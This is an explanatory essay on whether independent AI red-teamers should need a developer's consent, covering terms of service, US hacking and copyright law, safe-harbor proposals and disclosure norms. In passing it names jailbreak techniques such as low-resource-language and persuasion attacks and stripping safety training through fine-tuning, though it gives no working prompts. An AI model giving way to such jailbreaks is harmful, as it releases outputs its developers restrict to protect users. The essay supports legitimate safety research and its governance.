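# Asking First or Being Protected Afterwards: The Dispute over Consent in Independent AI Red-Teaming

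## Why testing someone else's AI system raises a question of consent

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified computer systems. The practice later became a trade in which clients hire people to attack their networks as real intruders would, then repair the weaknesses these attacks expose.

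*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a red team, in the security sense, is a group authorized to imitate an adversary. The client's consent is therefore part of the arrangement. AI researchers adopted the term and extended it to outsiders who test a system with or without the developer's agreement.

The work also changed, and an AI red-teamer might do no hacking at all, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Someone testing a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly types requests in ordinary language and looks for a "jailbreak", wording that gets the model past its developer's restrictions. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted an event at the hacker conference DEF CON where thousands of people signed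 up to attack eight language models in this way. One task was to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to get it to reveal a fake credit card number. The companies had supplied the models for the purpose, so the participants had permission.

AI testers also look for a broader range of flaws than ordinary security testers do. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, includes harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and risks from misuse of the system. Model theft and leaks of private data still count, but according to CSET's explainer, the focus on prompting has drawn attention away from them.

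US agencies do not quite agree on who does the testing. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the national standards institute NIST, describes a structured effort that often takes place "in collaboration with developers of AI". *AI Red Teaming*, from the cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the activity as evaluation by a third party, meaning someone other than the developer. The dispute over consent is about people such as a graduate student who jailbreaks a chatbot at home and tells nobody. That student fits the CISA definition much better than the NIST one.

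### Why outsiders test released systems

Developers test their own models before release, and some invite experts to help. Majumdar and colleagues compare this to acceptance testing in software, which has never caught everything because users and attackers keep changing what they do. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a survey of the channels for reporting AI flaws, add that developers are especially likely to miss problems when people use a system in settings the developers didn't anticipate. Billions of people now use general-purpose AI, so there are many such settings.

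The other two reasons for outside testing are the number of available testers and their independence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) estimates that thousands of people are willing to evaluate these systems, far more than any company employs or contracts. It also describes outsiders as valuable because they have no commercial ties to the company whose product they assess. Invited experts are at best a partial substitute, because the developer chose them.

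Outside researchers have found serious flaws in AI systems already in public use. The 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues lists attacks written in languages with few speakers online, attacks that rely on persuasion, and a way to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service without being detected. Longpre and colleagues were arguing for better protection of such research, and their list cannot show that the developers' own staff would have missed the same flaws.

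### Where permission comes in

Researchers can test some models without anyone's cooperation. Meta released its Llama models as downloadable files, and researchers adopted them partly because they could run attacks on their own machines without the risk of losing an account. Most leading systems, however, run on the developer's computers, and a tester reaches them through an account that the developer can close. Researchers also cannot study these systems from a distance, as they might study a search engine or public posts on a social network, because a chatbot's answers appear only to the user who asked.

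Every user who signs up for an account accepts the developer's terms of service, which are a contract. The usage policy lists the uses the developer forbids, and it usually rules out a range of legal outputs as well as illegal ones. Breaking the usage policy breaks the contract, and the developer may then close the account or sue.

To find out whether a model will write hate speech, a tester has to ask it for hate speech in many different ways, which the usage policy forbids. Longpre and colleagues report that in early 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed the flaws described above. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the same researchers, notes that the rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow jailbreaking even to assess threats to US national security.

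Developers wrote these rules to deter people who want the forbidden output for its own sake, and did not have researchers in mind. But a good-faith tester and a malicious user may send the same words, and the developer sees only those words and the account they came from. Advocates of researcher protection admit that telling the two apart is the hard part of their proposal.

### What an unapproved tester risks

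The most common problem on record is losing an account. The 2024 paper reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The only case it describes in detail is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. The suspensions cost Southen hundreds of dollars in all, which the company did not refund, and opening a new account was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The paper withholds the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check them. It also acknowledges that its sample leaves out anyone the rules had already scared off. Losing an account can also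 disrupt a researcher's other studies, since they may depend on the same account.

Users still cannot always tell what will trigger a ban. In October 2026 OpenAI emailed a security researcher with the username log4j to say it had disabled the researcher's ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse", the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reported in *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. The researcher had recently posted about gaining administrator control of a Samsung television, and denied having used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit the flaw. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what prompted the ban. The case did not involve a test of ChatGPT itself, so it is only indirect evidence about red-teamers.

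A tester risks a lawsuit from the developer and prosecution by the state as well as a ban, and in the United States the discussion of these legal risks centres on two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986, when about 2,000 computers had an internet connection, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) from EFF, a digital-rights group that has long campaigned to narrow the law. The act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access", but does not explain either phrase, and courts have disagreed about what conduct it covers. Companies can also sue under it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* notes. The other law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls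 access to a copyrighted work without the copyright owner's authority. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) gives the examples of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device and getting round the password on a music streaming service. It is doubtful that a chatbot's refusals count as such a lock. When researchers asked for an exemption covering AI research in 2024, the Copyright Office refused on the ground that the work was "not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

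Under both laws, whether an act is lawful can depend on the owner's permission, so a tester's lawyer would care a great deal about whether the developer gave it.

Longpre and colleagues call the legal risks real, but their precedents come mostly from neighbouring fields, where companies have used the CFAA against security researchers. Their nearest AI example comes from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, which OpenAI sought to have dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's probing of its model was hacking. Making that argument in defence is quite different from suing an academic who reports a jailbreak, though a cautious university might not want to rely on the difference.

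The U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 statement *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* directs federal prosecutors not to bring criminal charges under the CFAA over good-faith security research, meaning testing for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and primarily to promote safety. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a charge either. Companies can still sue, however, and because the policy concerns security flaws, it is unclear how far it protects someone who gets a model to produce racist text.

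### Rules that security researchers already had

Software companies faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, and many now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. It sets out which systems outside testers may probe, what they must leave alone, how to report a flaw, and how long to keep it quiet, usually 90 days. A company may also promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run these programmes for them.

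The large AI developers had taken up both by early 2024, but mostly for conventional security. Someone who found a way into other users' accounts could report it and perhaps get paid, but getting the model itself to write abuse was just a breach of the usage policy. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith.

The boundaries have changed since then but are still hard to follow. According to the 2026 survey by Longpre and colleagues, Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them in its reward programme and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Many of the AI researchers the survey team spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. In January 2026 HackerOne released a standard promise that companies can adopt, to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and exempt it from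 some of their terms of service. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, 2026).

### The letter of March 2024

The dispute took its present form in March 2024, when researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. Its organisers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Kevin Klyman of Stanford, announced it through the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University that had earlier proposed similar protection for research on social media. The 2024 paper, with 23 authors, set out the full case for protecting AI testers.

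*ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, by Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues, summarizes the open letter as claiming that the public needs independent evaluation of powerful AI systems, that company policies can discourage it, and that companies should therefore offer basic protection and fairer access. The proposed protection had two parts. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to close their accounts. Both would cover every kind of flaw, including outputs that usage policies forbid. Whether researchers had met the conditions would be judged after the test, and those who had broken them would lose the protection.

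Social media companies had used their terms of service to keep researchers out, and the organisers wanted to settle the matter for AI before the same practice became established. They could also point to a promise several AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper, but the paper still found that none of the seven developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) repeats the request and, like the earlier proposal, allows compliance to be judged afterwards if a dispute arises.

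The remaining dispute is over when the developer gets its say. One view is that outsiders should notify the developer before they start a test, or get its agreement. Supporters of this view want the company to know who is probing its system and why, so that it can tell researchers from attackers and keep its rules strict enough to stop the attackers. The other view, broadly that of the letter, is that researchers should be free to begin without asking and should answer for their conduct afterwards. Its supporters do not want a company to decide which flaws get investigated when those flaws might embarrass it. They do not rule out all advance checks, and the 2024 paper suggests that universities or nonprofits, rather than the developer, might vet researchers beforehand for protection against account bans.

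## Notification, approval, standing permission and protection after the fact

Asking first can mean notifying the developer or waiting for its agreement. Protection afterwards can come from the developer, a prosecutor or a statute. The two can overlap, because a developer can publish rules that permit everyone to test and later judge whether a particular tester followed them.

An imaginary study helps to tell these arrangements apart. To measure whether a chatbot gives self-harm advice to users who say they are minors, an adult researcher writes 300 conversations in which the user mentions being 13 or 15 and later asks about self-harm. The researcher sends them through an ordinary paid account and counts how often the chatbot gives advice it should have withheld. No child takes part and nobody breaks into any system, but the developer's usage policy forbids requests for self-harm content.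 To the developer, the account appears to belong to a child in danger or an adult seeking forbidden text.

### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior notification | The researcher; the developer learns of the test but has no vote | Before the test | The researcher's own plan |
| Prior approval | The developer | Before the test | An application describing the tester and the test |
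| Standing authorisation | The developer writes the rules and the researcher applies them | Rules before the test, any check afterwards | The published rules, then the record of what the researcher did |
| Promise not to enforce | The developer | After the test | The researcher's report and conduct |
| Prosecutors' restraint | Prosecutors | After the test | Evidence of conduct and purpose |
| Statutory exemption or defence | Lawmakers or regulators set the terms and a court applies them | Terms before the test, ruling afterwards | Whatever the two sides put to the court |

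Under prior notification, the researcher emails the developer the account name, the dates and a description of the planned conversations, then starts without waiting for a reply. Notice by itself does not waive the usage policy, so the developer may still close the account. Notice protects the researcher only if the developer has promised something in return, such as checking a list of registered studies before suspending anyone. If the researcher misjudges the test and it causes harm, the developer at least knows whom to contact.

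Under prior approval, the researcher sends the same description and waits for an answer. If the developer wrongly approves someone who wanted the self-harm text for its own sake, it can withdraw approval once it notices. If it wrongly refuses, the study doesn't happen, and hardly anyone outside the company will know that it could have. Silence can also amount to refusal. Longpre and colleagues complain that developers' researcher access programmes often don't tell applicants they were rejected.

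With standing authorisation, a researcher does not have to wait. The project disclose.io, which drafts model policies for organisations to copy, describes this arrangement in *Level 4 — Full Safe Harbor*. The organisation explicitly permits testing, treats it as authorised under hacking and copyright law, and waives its own terms of service for that testing. Our researcher reads the rules, decides that the 300 conversations fall within them, and begins. That decision may be wrong, for instance if the rules cover only conventional security flaws. The project's model clause, *Safe Harbor*, rules out legal action over "accidental, good-faith violations", but it is unclear whether this would excuse an entire study outside the stated scope.

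A promise not to enforce is weaker. *Level 3 — Partial Safe Harbor*, from disclose.io, summarizes it as safe to report but not necessarily safe to test. The developer says it won't sue, but it never agrees to the testing. Our researcher can send in the results without much fear of a lawsuit from that company. But the 300 conversations still breach the company's terms, so it may close the account, and its promise does not bind anyone else.

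The U.S. Department of Justice's charging policy is the leading American example of a state promise not to prosecute, but our researcher could not rely on it, since bad advice to a teenager may not count as a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, said more generally in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A researcher charged by mistake also cannot enforce the policy in court. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, 2026) notes that the department itself says the policy creates no enforceable right.

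Statutory protection does not depend on anyone's goodwill. It can be an exemption, which takes conduct outside a prohibition, or a defence, which excuses conduct that the prohibition covers. US copyright rules already exempt good-faith security research from the ban on bypassing technical locks, but the exemption is no defence under other laws, including the CFAA. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* found that the Office's refusal of a wider AI exemption had clarified the position of some common testing techniques, though our study looks more like the trustworthiness research that the refusal left unprotected. State legislatures have not filled the gap. In August 2026, disclose.io reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI and found the phrase "good faith" in several, but only for developers' own statements or for employees who report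 wrongdoing.

If a court misapplies a statute, the researcher can appeal, at some expense. Winning would not necessarily restore the researcher's account, because a law that bars a lawsuit does not require a company to keep serving a customer.

### Notice before testing and notice before publication

The dispute over asking first concerns notice before a test, not notice before publication, which most security researchers accept. In the latter practice, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. This period is often 90 days, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

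Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the most exact versions. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company has 90 days from the team's report to release a fix. If it does so in time, the team publishes details 30 days after the fix, so a flaw repaired on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If it does not, the team publishes on day 90, though it may allow two more weeks if the company is nearly ready. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

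The company cannot delay this deadline by objecting. Notice before publication is therefore a much smaller concession than it may sound, since the researcher chooses what to test, finishes testing, and has a date on which to publish. Chinese law removes that date. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, it has forbidden researchers since September 2021 to publish details of a flaw before a fix is available, so a company could presumably keep them quiet indefinitely by never fixing the flaw.

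AI researchers have been inconsistent about notifying providers before publishing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack on the privacy of chatbot conversations. The researchers told 28 providers about it in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put defences in place, but some other providers had declined to act, and several never answered despite repeated messages. Requiring those providers' agreement before publication would have kept the attack secret, whereas notifying them gave the willing providers about five months to defend against it.

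Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, looked for this kind of notice in 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and concluded that the field had not widely adopted it. They searched each paper for words such as "disclose" and "contact", so they would have missed researchers who notified a company but didn't say so in the paper. They observe that most researchers in the field have no mandate from the organisations whose models they test, and compare them to "gray hat" hackers, who enter systems without permission in the hope of improving security. Their recommendations include harm reduction and notice before publication.

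Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find. They propose borrowing the system that cybersecurity already has. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, so this request for more contact with developers comes from the testing side.

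The 90-day convention doesn't fit the self-harm study well. The study would find a rate, perhaps 12 bad answers in 300, and a developer might lower that rate without ever being able to announce a fix. Real teenagers could also receive the same advice during the 90 days. Project Zero shortens its deadline to seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and the researcher could make a similar case for publishing early. But publishing the exact wording that draws out the advice could help people misuse it, so the researcher might release the rate quickly and withhold the conversations.

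### Permission for a person and permission for a kind of conduct

A developer can give permission to particular people, by vetting applicants, or to anyone who follows set rules. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI takes the first approach with its network of outside red-teamers, choosing the members and commissioning their work. Under the second approach, a developer could let anyone run scripted conversations about self-harm as long as no real minors take part and the tester keeps the transcripts private. Permission then depends on following those rules, regardless of the tester's credentials.

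The large cloud companies have moved from reviewing individual requests towards rules that depend more on what a customer proposes to do than on who the customer is. AWS (2016), Amazon's cloud business, advised customers to request authorisation before attacking their own rented systems, because such tests "can be indistinguishable from abusive behavior", and promised to follow up within two business days. AWS now requires no approval for penetration tests (simulated break-ins) on resources in the customer's own account. It still asks for a request at least 14 business days before a network stress test above set limits, and for a request to run simulated phishing or malware testing.

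Microsoft stopped requiring pre-approval for tests on its Azure cloud in June 2017, and it no longer requires notice. Testers must follow published rules, which forbid any attempt to knock a service offline. Microsoft's automated systems still flag some legitimate tests, and the company reserves the right to interrupt a valid test. A flagged tester is supposed to reply with proof of the customer's authorisation and a description of the work, and Microsoft advises keeping these documents ready.

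These cases show that a company can stop asking for notice even though tests look like attacks. They are an imperfect guide to chatbots, because the customers are mostly testing things they built themselves, whereas a chatbot belongs to its developer, and AWS still forbids customers to test its own services. Microsoft's rules go further than Amazon's here, encouraging testers to try to break out of shared services and "AI system boundaries", provided they stop and report as soon as they succeed.

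### The commitments proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues drafted their proposal around US law, as a set of promises that a developer could publish. The legal safe harbor rules out both lawsuits and threats of legal action, and its four clauses protect our researcher to rather different degrees.

- The developer gives up any DMCA claim over the bypassing of technical protections. This may matter little for a test that only gets round a chatbot's refusals.
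- It considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. This removes the main argument that the developer could make in a hacking suit.
- It waives the parts of its terms and usage policy that would forbid the research, but only for that research. The 300 conversations become permissible, and the researcher's other use of the account stays under the ordinary rules.
- If somebody else sues, the developer will make it known that the research was in good faith. It does not promise to pay for a lawyer, even though the paper's abstract speaks of "indemnifying" researchers.

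The technical safe harbor is softer, because the developer promises only "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers who keep its rules. It also promises not to limit research because the results may go against its interests, which would stop it from shutting down the self-harm study to avoid bad publicity. The developer also offers a research access programme with independent and timely review, an open appeals process for restricted accounts, and reinstatement of researchers it has wrongly penalised. So if an automatic filter closes our researcher's account at conversation 40, the researcher can appeal and get it back. None of the clauses covers refunds or lost time.

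In exchange, researchers must test only systems that the developer has declared in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, "usually 90 days". They must not invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service or damage data. A tester who comes across other people's confidential information must stop, report it at once and delete every copy. These duties do not include telling the developer before starting.

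Longpre and colleagues defend protection after the fact with an argument that Abdo and co-authors made in 2022 about social media research: a safe harbor should depend on the conditions of access rather than on who gets access. A malicious user would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher, because a court would examine what the user had done.

But an appendix to the same paper sketches how the technical safe harbor might work, and it requires researchers to register in advance. They give their names, account identifiers, institutions, topics, the sensitive subjects they expect to touch, and a timeline. When the developer's systems flag an account, staff look for a registration and may suspend the account if they find none. If they find one, they check whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the violations match the registered plan, and whether the researcher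 has broken the disclosure rules. The company may still suspend a researcher who passes these checks if it has concerns, but it must then contact the institution and give its reasons. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

This is prior notification in exchange for something. It also brings back permission based on who the researcher is, because an unaffiliated researcher would fail the institutional test however careful the study was. Reid Southen, the artist whose Midjourney suspensions the paper describes, might well have failed it. The paper presents the appendix only as a sketch, and the list of acceptable institutions would be open to negotiation. Still, the appendix means that the proposal is not purely one of protection "after the fact".

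A practical reason to treat the two kinds of protection differently is that a lawsuit takes months, which gives a judge time to examine the researcher's conduct, while a filter may close an account within seconds based only on the words in the chat. Registration gives the company other information to consider.

### HackerOne's statement of January 2026

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is much shorter than the 2024 proposal and covers only research "reported to us while this program is active". A graduate student who jailbreaks a chatbot could claim its protection only after reporting the results.

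A company that adopts the statement makes three promises. It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from terms and usage policies that would interfere with the work. It will not sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections. If someone else takes legal action, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the relevant information.

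HackerOne defines good faith more broadly than the Justice Department does. The department protects testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" if that is the sole purpose. HackerOne adds any "unintended outcome" and drops the word "solely". A chatbot that gives self-harm advice to a 13-year-old is plainly an unintended outcome, so the study would qualify if the researcher designed it to avoid harm and used the results mainly to make the system safer. HackerOne says the definition may not cover conduct such as withholding findings until someone pays, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying the system to build a competitor.

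The statement has no counterpart to the technical safe harbor. A company would be inconsistent if it closed a researcher's account for breaching a term from which it had exempted them, but the statement gives the researcher no right of appeal and no promise of reinstatement. It also sets no waiting period before publication, leaving that to each company's programme.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default for new programmes, but companies must opt in to its AI safe harbor. Adopting it does not enlarge the list of systems that outsiders may test, so a company could display the badge and still leave its main chatbot off the list. A company that has opted in can switch the setting off only through its HackerOne representative.

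The final clause partly restores asking first, since researchers should contact the company before doing anything they think may be inconsistent with the definition or that the policy doesn't address. An adult researcher posing as a suicidal child might well be unsure whether to ask. The clause uses the word "should" and doesn't specify what happens if the researcher doesn't write, or writes and gets no answer.

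### Consent in advance, and who judges good faith

A developer that publishes a safe harbor has consented to the tests it covers. By calling good-faith research "authorized", it gives researchers the permission that matters under hacking law, even if it never learns their names. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes these commitments as "explicit testing permissions" that developers can post on their websites without waiting for legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists developers' permission among what outside evaluators need.

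Standing permission is a form of consent, so the developer sets its limits. It can leave a product out or rewrite the rules for future tests. Only prosecutors' restraint and statutory protection are independent of the company's wishes, so anyone who thinks a company should have no say over who tests its products needs a law. The letter of March 2024 asked mainly for voluntary promises. Its supporters and those who want researchers to ask first still disagree about whether each study needs its own permission or notice, and about who decides afterwards whether a researcher behaved well.

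Companies have often kept for themselves the decision about whether a researcher acted in good faith. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a generous safe harbor in its bug bounty, authorising research under both the CFAA and the DMCA. But it reserves "the sole right" to determine whether a breach of the rules was accidental or in good faith, and says that contacting it beforehand is "a significant factor" in the decision. GitHub does not require researchers to ask first, but those who read this and are unsure whether their work is allowed will probably ask anyway.

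Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that good faith should not be judged at the company's sole discretion. HackerOne takes the same view in its guidance to companies, which it framed around security research. It says the two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, should look to best practices and standards. It also says a company may not remove protection retroactively. The short statement that companies adopt includes none of this and does not specify who judges good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that safe harbors could refer to best practices set by a new oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

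Suppose our researcher reports the 12 bad answers, hears nothing for three weeks, and then publishes the rate because children are using the chatbot every day. The developer says this broke the 90-day confidentiality rule and so was not in good faith. Under terms like GitHub's, the developer would decide whether its promise still held. Under HackerOne's guidance, the two sides would look to best practice, and under the 2024 proposal the researcher might have to justify the decision in court. Best practice would probably not help much, because Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the researchers they spoke to disagreed widely about whether and when to notify a company before publishing.

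## How the law has treated the duty to ask first

Computer security researchers were arguing about permission long before people began jailbreaking chatbots. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, but the same section makes exceptions for researchers. The exception for encryption research requires them to try to get permission first, while the exception for security testing requires them to have it.

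### The exceptions of 1998

Section 1201(g) covers encryption research, roughly the study of weaknesses in the scrambling that protects films, music and other works. Under the text reproduced on the reference site Digital Law Online, a researcher may break the encryption on a published work if four conditions are met. The researcher must have obtained the copy lawfully, need to break the encryption for the research, and have "made a good faith effort to obtain authorization before the circumvention". The act must also not infringe copyright or violate any other law.

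The researcher must try to get permission but does not have to receive it. If a record company refuses a cryptographer's request and the cryptographer goes ahead anyway, the refusal alone does not remove the protection. The rule is therefore closer to prior notification than to prior approval, although Congress did not specify how hard the researcher must try or how long the company has to answer.

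A court deciding whether the exception applies must also consider how the researcher shared the results, whether the researcher studies, works or has training in the field, and whether and when the copyright owner received the findings. A 2002 conference slide from USENIX, an association of computing researchers, summarizes the qualifications factor as "Ph.D., job?". An amateur who asked permission and worked carefully could still be unsure of protection.

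Section 1201(j), on security testing, came late in the drafting. According to Digital Law Online, which quotes their report, the House and Senate negotiators saw that the encryption exception might be too narrow for some legitimate tests. They did not want to stop organisations from testing their own defences or hiring specialist companies to do so. They had in mind a client and a contractor, as in traditional red-teaming, and the statute follows that model. It defines security testing as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, "with the authorization of the owner or operator", so a test without that authorisation falls outside the definition, however careful the tester was.

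The two exceptions also differ in who must be asked. An encryption researcher has to ask the copyright owner, according to a U.S. Copyright Office study of section 1201(g), while a security tester needs permission from the owner or operator of the computer. Someone testing the security of software on their own laptop can therefore authorise the test themselves. But the developer of a hosted chatbot usually owns the program and controls the computers it runs on, so under either exception the researcher would have to ask the company whose product they are testing.

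Researchers objected that these rules did not fit how they worked. *The Digital Dilemma* (2000), a National Academies report on copyright, described circumvention as "a bread-and-butter work practice" in cryptology and security research, and added that copyright owners were relying on the same researchers to build better digital locks. Section 1201(j) is also a rather poor fit for research meant for publication, because it favours testers who use their results solely for the owner's or operator's security, or who share them directly with the developer.

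The Copyright Office came to agree with much of this, and in a 2017 policy study it recommended that Congress ease the permission requirement in section 1201(j) and remove the duty to seek permission from section 1201(g). Researchers still depend on temporary exemptions.

### Temporary exemptions for security research

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions from the ban on circumvention for particular classes of works, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is hindering lawful uses, or probably will, and the Register recommends it only when "the preponderance of the evidence" supports it, as the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explains in its most recent final rule. This standard means that the supporters' case must be more likely right than wrong.

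In the 2015 round, researchers asked for an exemption for good-faith security research on software. The cryptographer Matthew Green filed a comment in support, on a proposed class covering programs, databases and devices. The exemption they got was narrower, covering consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices. It applied only if the researcher had acquired the device lawfully, worked in a controlled environment and broke no other law, including the CFAA. It did not require researchers to get the manufacturer's permission or even to ask for it.

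Later rounds loosened the other conditions. In 2018 the Librarian removed the limits on types of device. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2021) ended the rule that a researcher who broke another law, such as a hacking law, would forfeit the exemption.

The exemption covers a program on a "lawfully acquired device or machine", but still requires permission from the owner or operator to work on somebody else's computer. Someone who buys a second-hand voting machine can take its software apart without asking its maker, but needs the county's permission to probe the county's live election server. The same distinction applies to AI. A researcher who downloads a Llama model to a personal computer resembles the buyer of the voting machine, while a researcher who tests ChatGPT is working on OpenAI's computers.

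A decade without a duty to ask seems fairly reassuring for work on the researcher's own equipment, since the Office has kept renewing the exemption. But the exemption has not ended legal threats. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) report that copyright holders threatened one of them with litigation over research on voting systems during the previous three years. The two computer scientists, who were among the original proponents in 2015, also know of software companies that threatened journalists who reported on such research. They had reason to stress the threats because they were asking the government to keep the exemption, but they made these statements under penalty of perjury.

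The process also takes a lot of time. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, describes dozens of organisations spending thousands of hours on the 2023–24 round to get permission for activities that copyright law already allowed, including security research. Although researchers no longer need permission from each manufacturer, someone has to ask the government again every three years.

### Authorisation under the hacking law

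The copyright ban applies to a tester only when a technical lock protects a copyrighted work. The CFAA reaches further because every hosted model runs on someone else's computer. *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime*, a brief from the Washington think tank New America, argues that both laws penalise methods that security testing needs and that neither contains a general, permanent exemption for researchers.

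In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court settled part of the dispute over what the CFAA forbids. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed its use only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he did not "exceed authorized access". A person does that by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and Van Buren was allowed into that database, even though he searched it for an improper reason.

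The majority described its test as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area within it. A footnote left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. That question matters for AI testing because a usage policy is a contract.

The adult researcher from the previous section, who poses as a teenager in 300 conversations about self-harm, uses an ordinary account and the same window as everyone else. The usage policy forbids certain requests but does not put any part of the computer off limits. Under the reasoning in *Van Buren*, breaking that policy looks much more like a breach of contract than hacking, and a federal trial court had already held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking a website's terms for research was not a crime under the Act. The researcher's position would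 be weaker if the developer closed the account and the researcher opened another under a false name, because the developer would by then have revoked the researcher's access.

A researcher who asks permission and is told to stay away could be in a worse legal position than one who never asked. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept gathering data through Facebook users' accounts after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The court also held that breaching the terms of use would not have been enough by itself. However, the decision predates *Van Buren*, and a developer's refusal to approve one study is not necessarily a withdrawal of access.

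### What the 2022 charging policy protects

The Justice Department then limited its own use of the Act in its May 2022 charging policy. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that, for prosecutors to decline a case, the available evidence should show that the defendant both conducted and intended to conduct good-faith security research.

The US Justice Department took its definition of good-faith security research almost word for word from the copyright exemption, but left out the condition that testing on somebody else's computer requires the owner's or operator's authorisation. Its policy doesn't require notice either. Good faith depends on the tester's purpose and care.

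The policy also addresses people who only break a website's rules. The U.S. Department of Justice said that conduct such as embellishing a dating profile against the site's terms, using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them, or checking sports scores at work would not by itself justify charges. It said it would concentrate on people who had no authorisation at all, or who knowingly entered a part of a computer that their authorisation did not cover, such as other users' email. This part of the policy probably protects the self-harm study more than the research clause does, because it applies whether or not bad advice to a teenager counts as a security flaw.

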